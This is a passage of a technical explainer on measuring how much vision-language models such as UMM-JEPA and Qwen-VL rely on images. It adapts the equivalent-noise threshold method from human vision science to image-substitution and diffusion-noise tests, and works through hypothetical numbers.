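Zhou and colleagues also replaced each picture with an unrelated one of the same size. This removes all the original evidence, so robustness to missing pixels can't explain an unchanged answer. Accuracy fell by 24.3 points for UMM-JEPA and 20.7 for Qwen-VL, and the correct answer's log-probability fell by 0.472 and 0.424 nats, respectively. They conclude that UMM-JEPA depends more on the specific image than Qwen-VL does.

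Zeroing half of the patches lowered UMM-JEPA's score by 30% as much as a wrong picture did, and Qwen-VL's by only 11% as much. If the models differed only in how much they relied on the picture, these percentages should be about the same. Most of the difference in the patch test therefore seems to come from how robust each model is, or from which parts of the picture it uses. The comparison between models is uncertain in both experiments, because the gaps are only 15 and 11 questions out of 300.

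The same approach works for noise. The researcher measures how far an answer's log-odds fall when the image is replaced with pure noise, then finds the noise level that produces half of that fall. The size of the fall indicates how much the answer relies on the image, and the noise level indicates how robust that answer is to noise. Suppose two models both have log-odds of 4.0 for "yellow" on a clean image and 3.8 at a signal fraction of 0.5. With pure noise, one is still at 3.8 while the other has dropped to 0.2. A test at 0.5 alone would have missed the second model's dependence on the image.

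### Why vision scientists measure more than one noise level

Researchers who study human eyesight have long used noise to separate different causes of the same performance. Pelli and Farell (1999), in *Why use noise?*, explain a method based on thresholds. The experimenter finds the faintest letter that a person can identify at a chosen success rate, first on a plain background and then with noise added. The strength of the letter is its contrast energy $E$, which is its squared contrast summed over its area. For white noise of strength $N$, the threshold follows a straight line:

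$$E = D^*\,(N + N_{\text{eq}})$$

$N_{\text{eq}}$ is the equivalent noise, the amount of noise that the observer's own visual system seems to add to the picture. $D^*$ is the signal-to-noise ratio the observer needs once that internal noise is included. If $E_0$ is the threshold without added noise, two measurements are enough to find both:

$$N_{\text{eq}} = \frac{E_0}{E-E_0}\,N, \qquad D^* = \frac{E-E_0}{N}$$

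Two observers can be equally good without noise for different reasons, as in this example.

| | $E_0$ (no noise) | $E$ at $N=4$ | $N_{\text{eq}}$ | $D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer A | 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Observer B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

Observer A has little internal noise but needs a strong signal relative to the total noise. Observer B makes better use of the signal but has more internal noise, so the added noise affects it less. Something similar could happen in a VLM. If its encoder already blurs or discards much of the fine detail in a clean picture, noise that hides the same detail will hardly affect its answers, and the model will look robust to noise because it had already lost the information.

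Pelli and Farell also calculate a person's efficiency by dividing the threshold of an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the picture, by the rise in the human threshold, $E-E_0$. One person's efficiency was about ten times lower for detecting a letter than for identifying it, but the equivalent noise was about the same for both tasks. A single threshold would have combined efficiency and equivalent noise.

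The amount of noise has to suit the task. Pelli and Farell advise using enough to at least double the threshold, but not so much that the observer can no longer do the task. For a VLM, this means choosing noise levels at which some answers stay the same and others change.

Forward diffusion needs one adjustment, because it weakens the picture as it adds noise. Let $e$ be the summed squared pixel difference between clean pictures with and without the chair, and let $\bar\alpha$ be the signal fraction at which the model reaches the chosen accuracy. The equation becomes

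$$\bar\alpha\,e = D^*\,(1-\bar\alpha + N_{\text{eq}})$$

Testing one chair gives one equation with two unknowns, $D^*$ and $N_{\text{eq}}$, so the researcher has to repeat the test with a fainter or bolder chair. Suppose a model reaches 75% accuracy at $\bar\alpha = 0.5$ for a faint chair with $e = 50$, and at $\bar\alpha = 0.2$ for a bolder one with $e = 185$. Solving the two equations gives $D^* = 40$ and $N_{\text{eq}} = 0.125$. The best possible detector of a known chair needs a $D^*$ of only 1.8 for the same accuracy, so the model's efficiency is about 4.5%. Half of the test pictures should have no chair, because otherwise a model that tends to answer "yes" would seem better at detecting chairs than it is.

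These numbers would be harder to interpret for a VLM than for a simple detector. Baldwin, Baker and Hess (2016) explain in *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?* that the method measures internal noise in a linear system. A VLM is highly nonlinear, and its answer probabilities for a given input are normally fixed, so $N_{\text{eq}}$ would summarise the information it loses rather than measure random noise. The straight line is also only an assumption for a VLM. A line can be drawn through any two thresholds, so the researcher needs at least a third to test that assumption.
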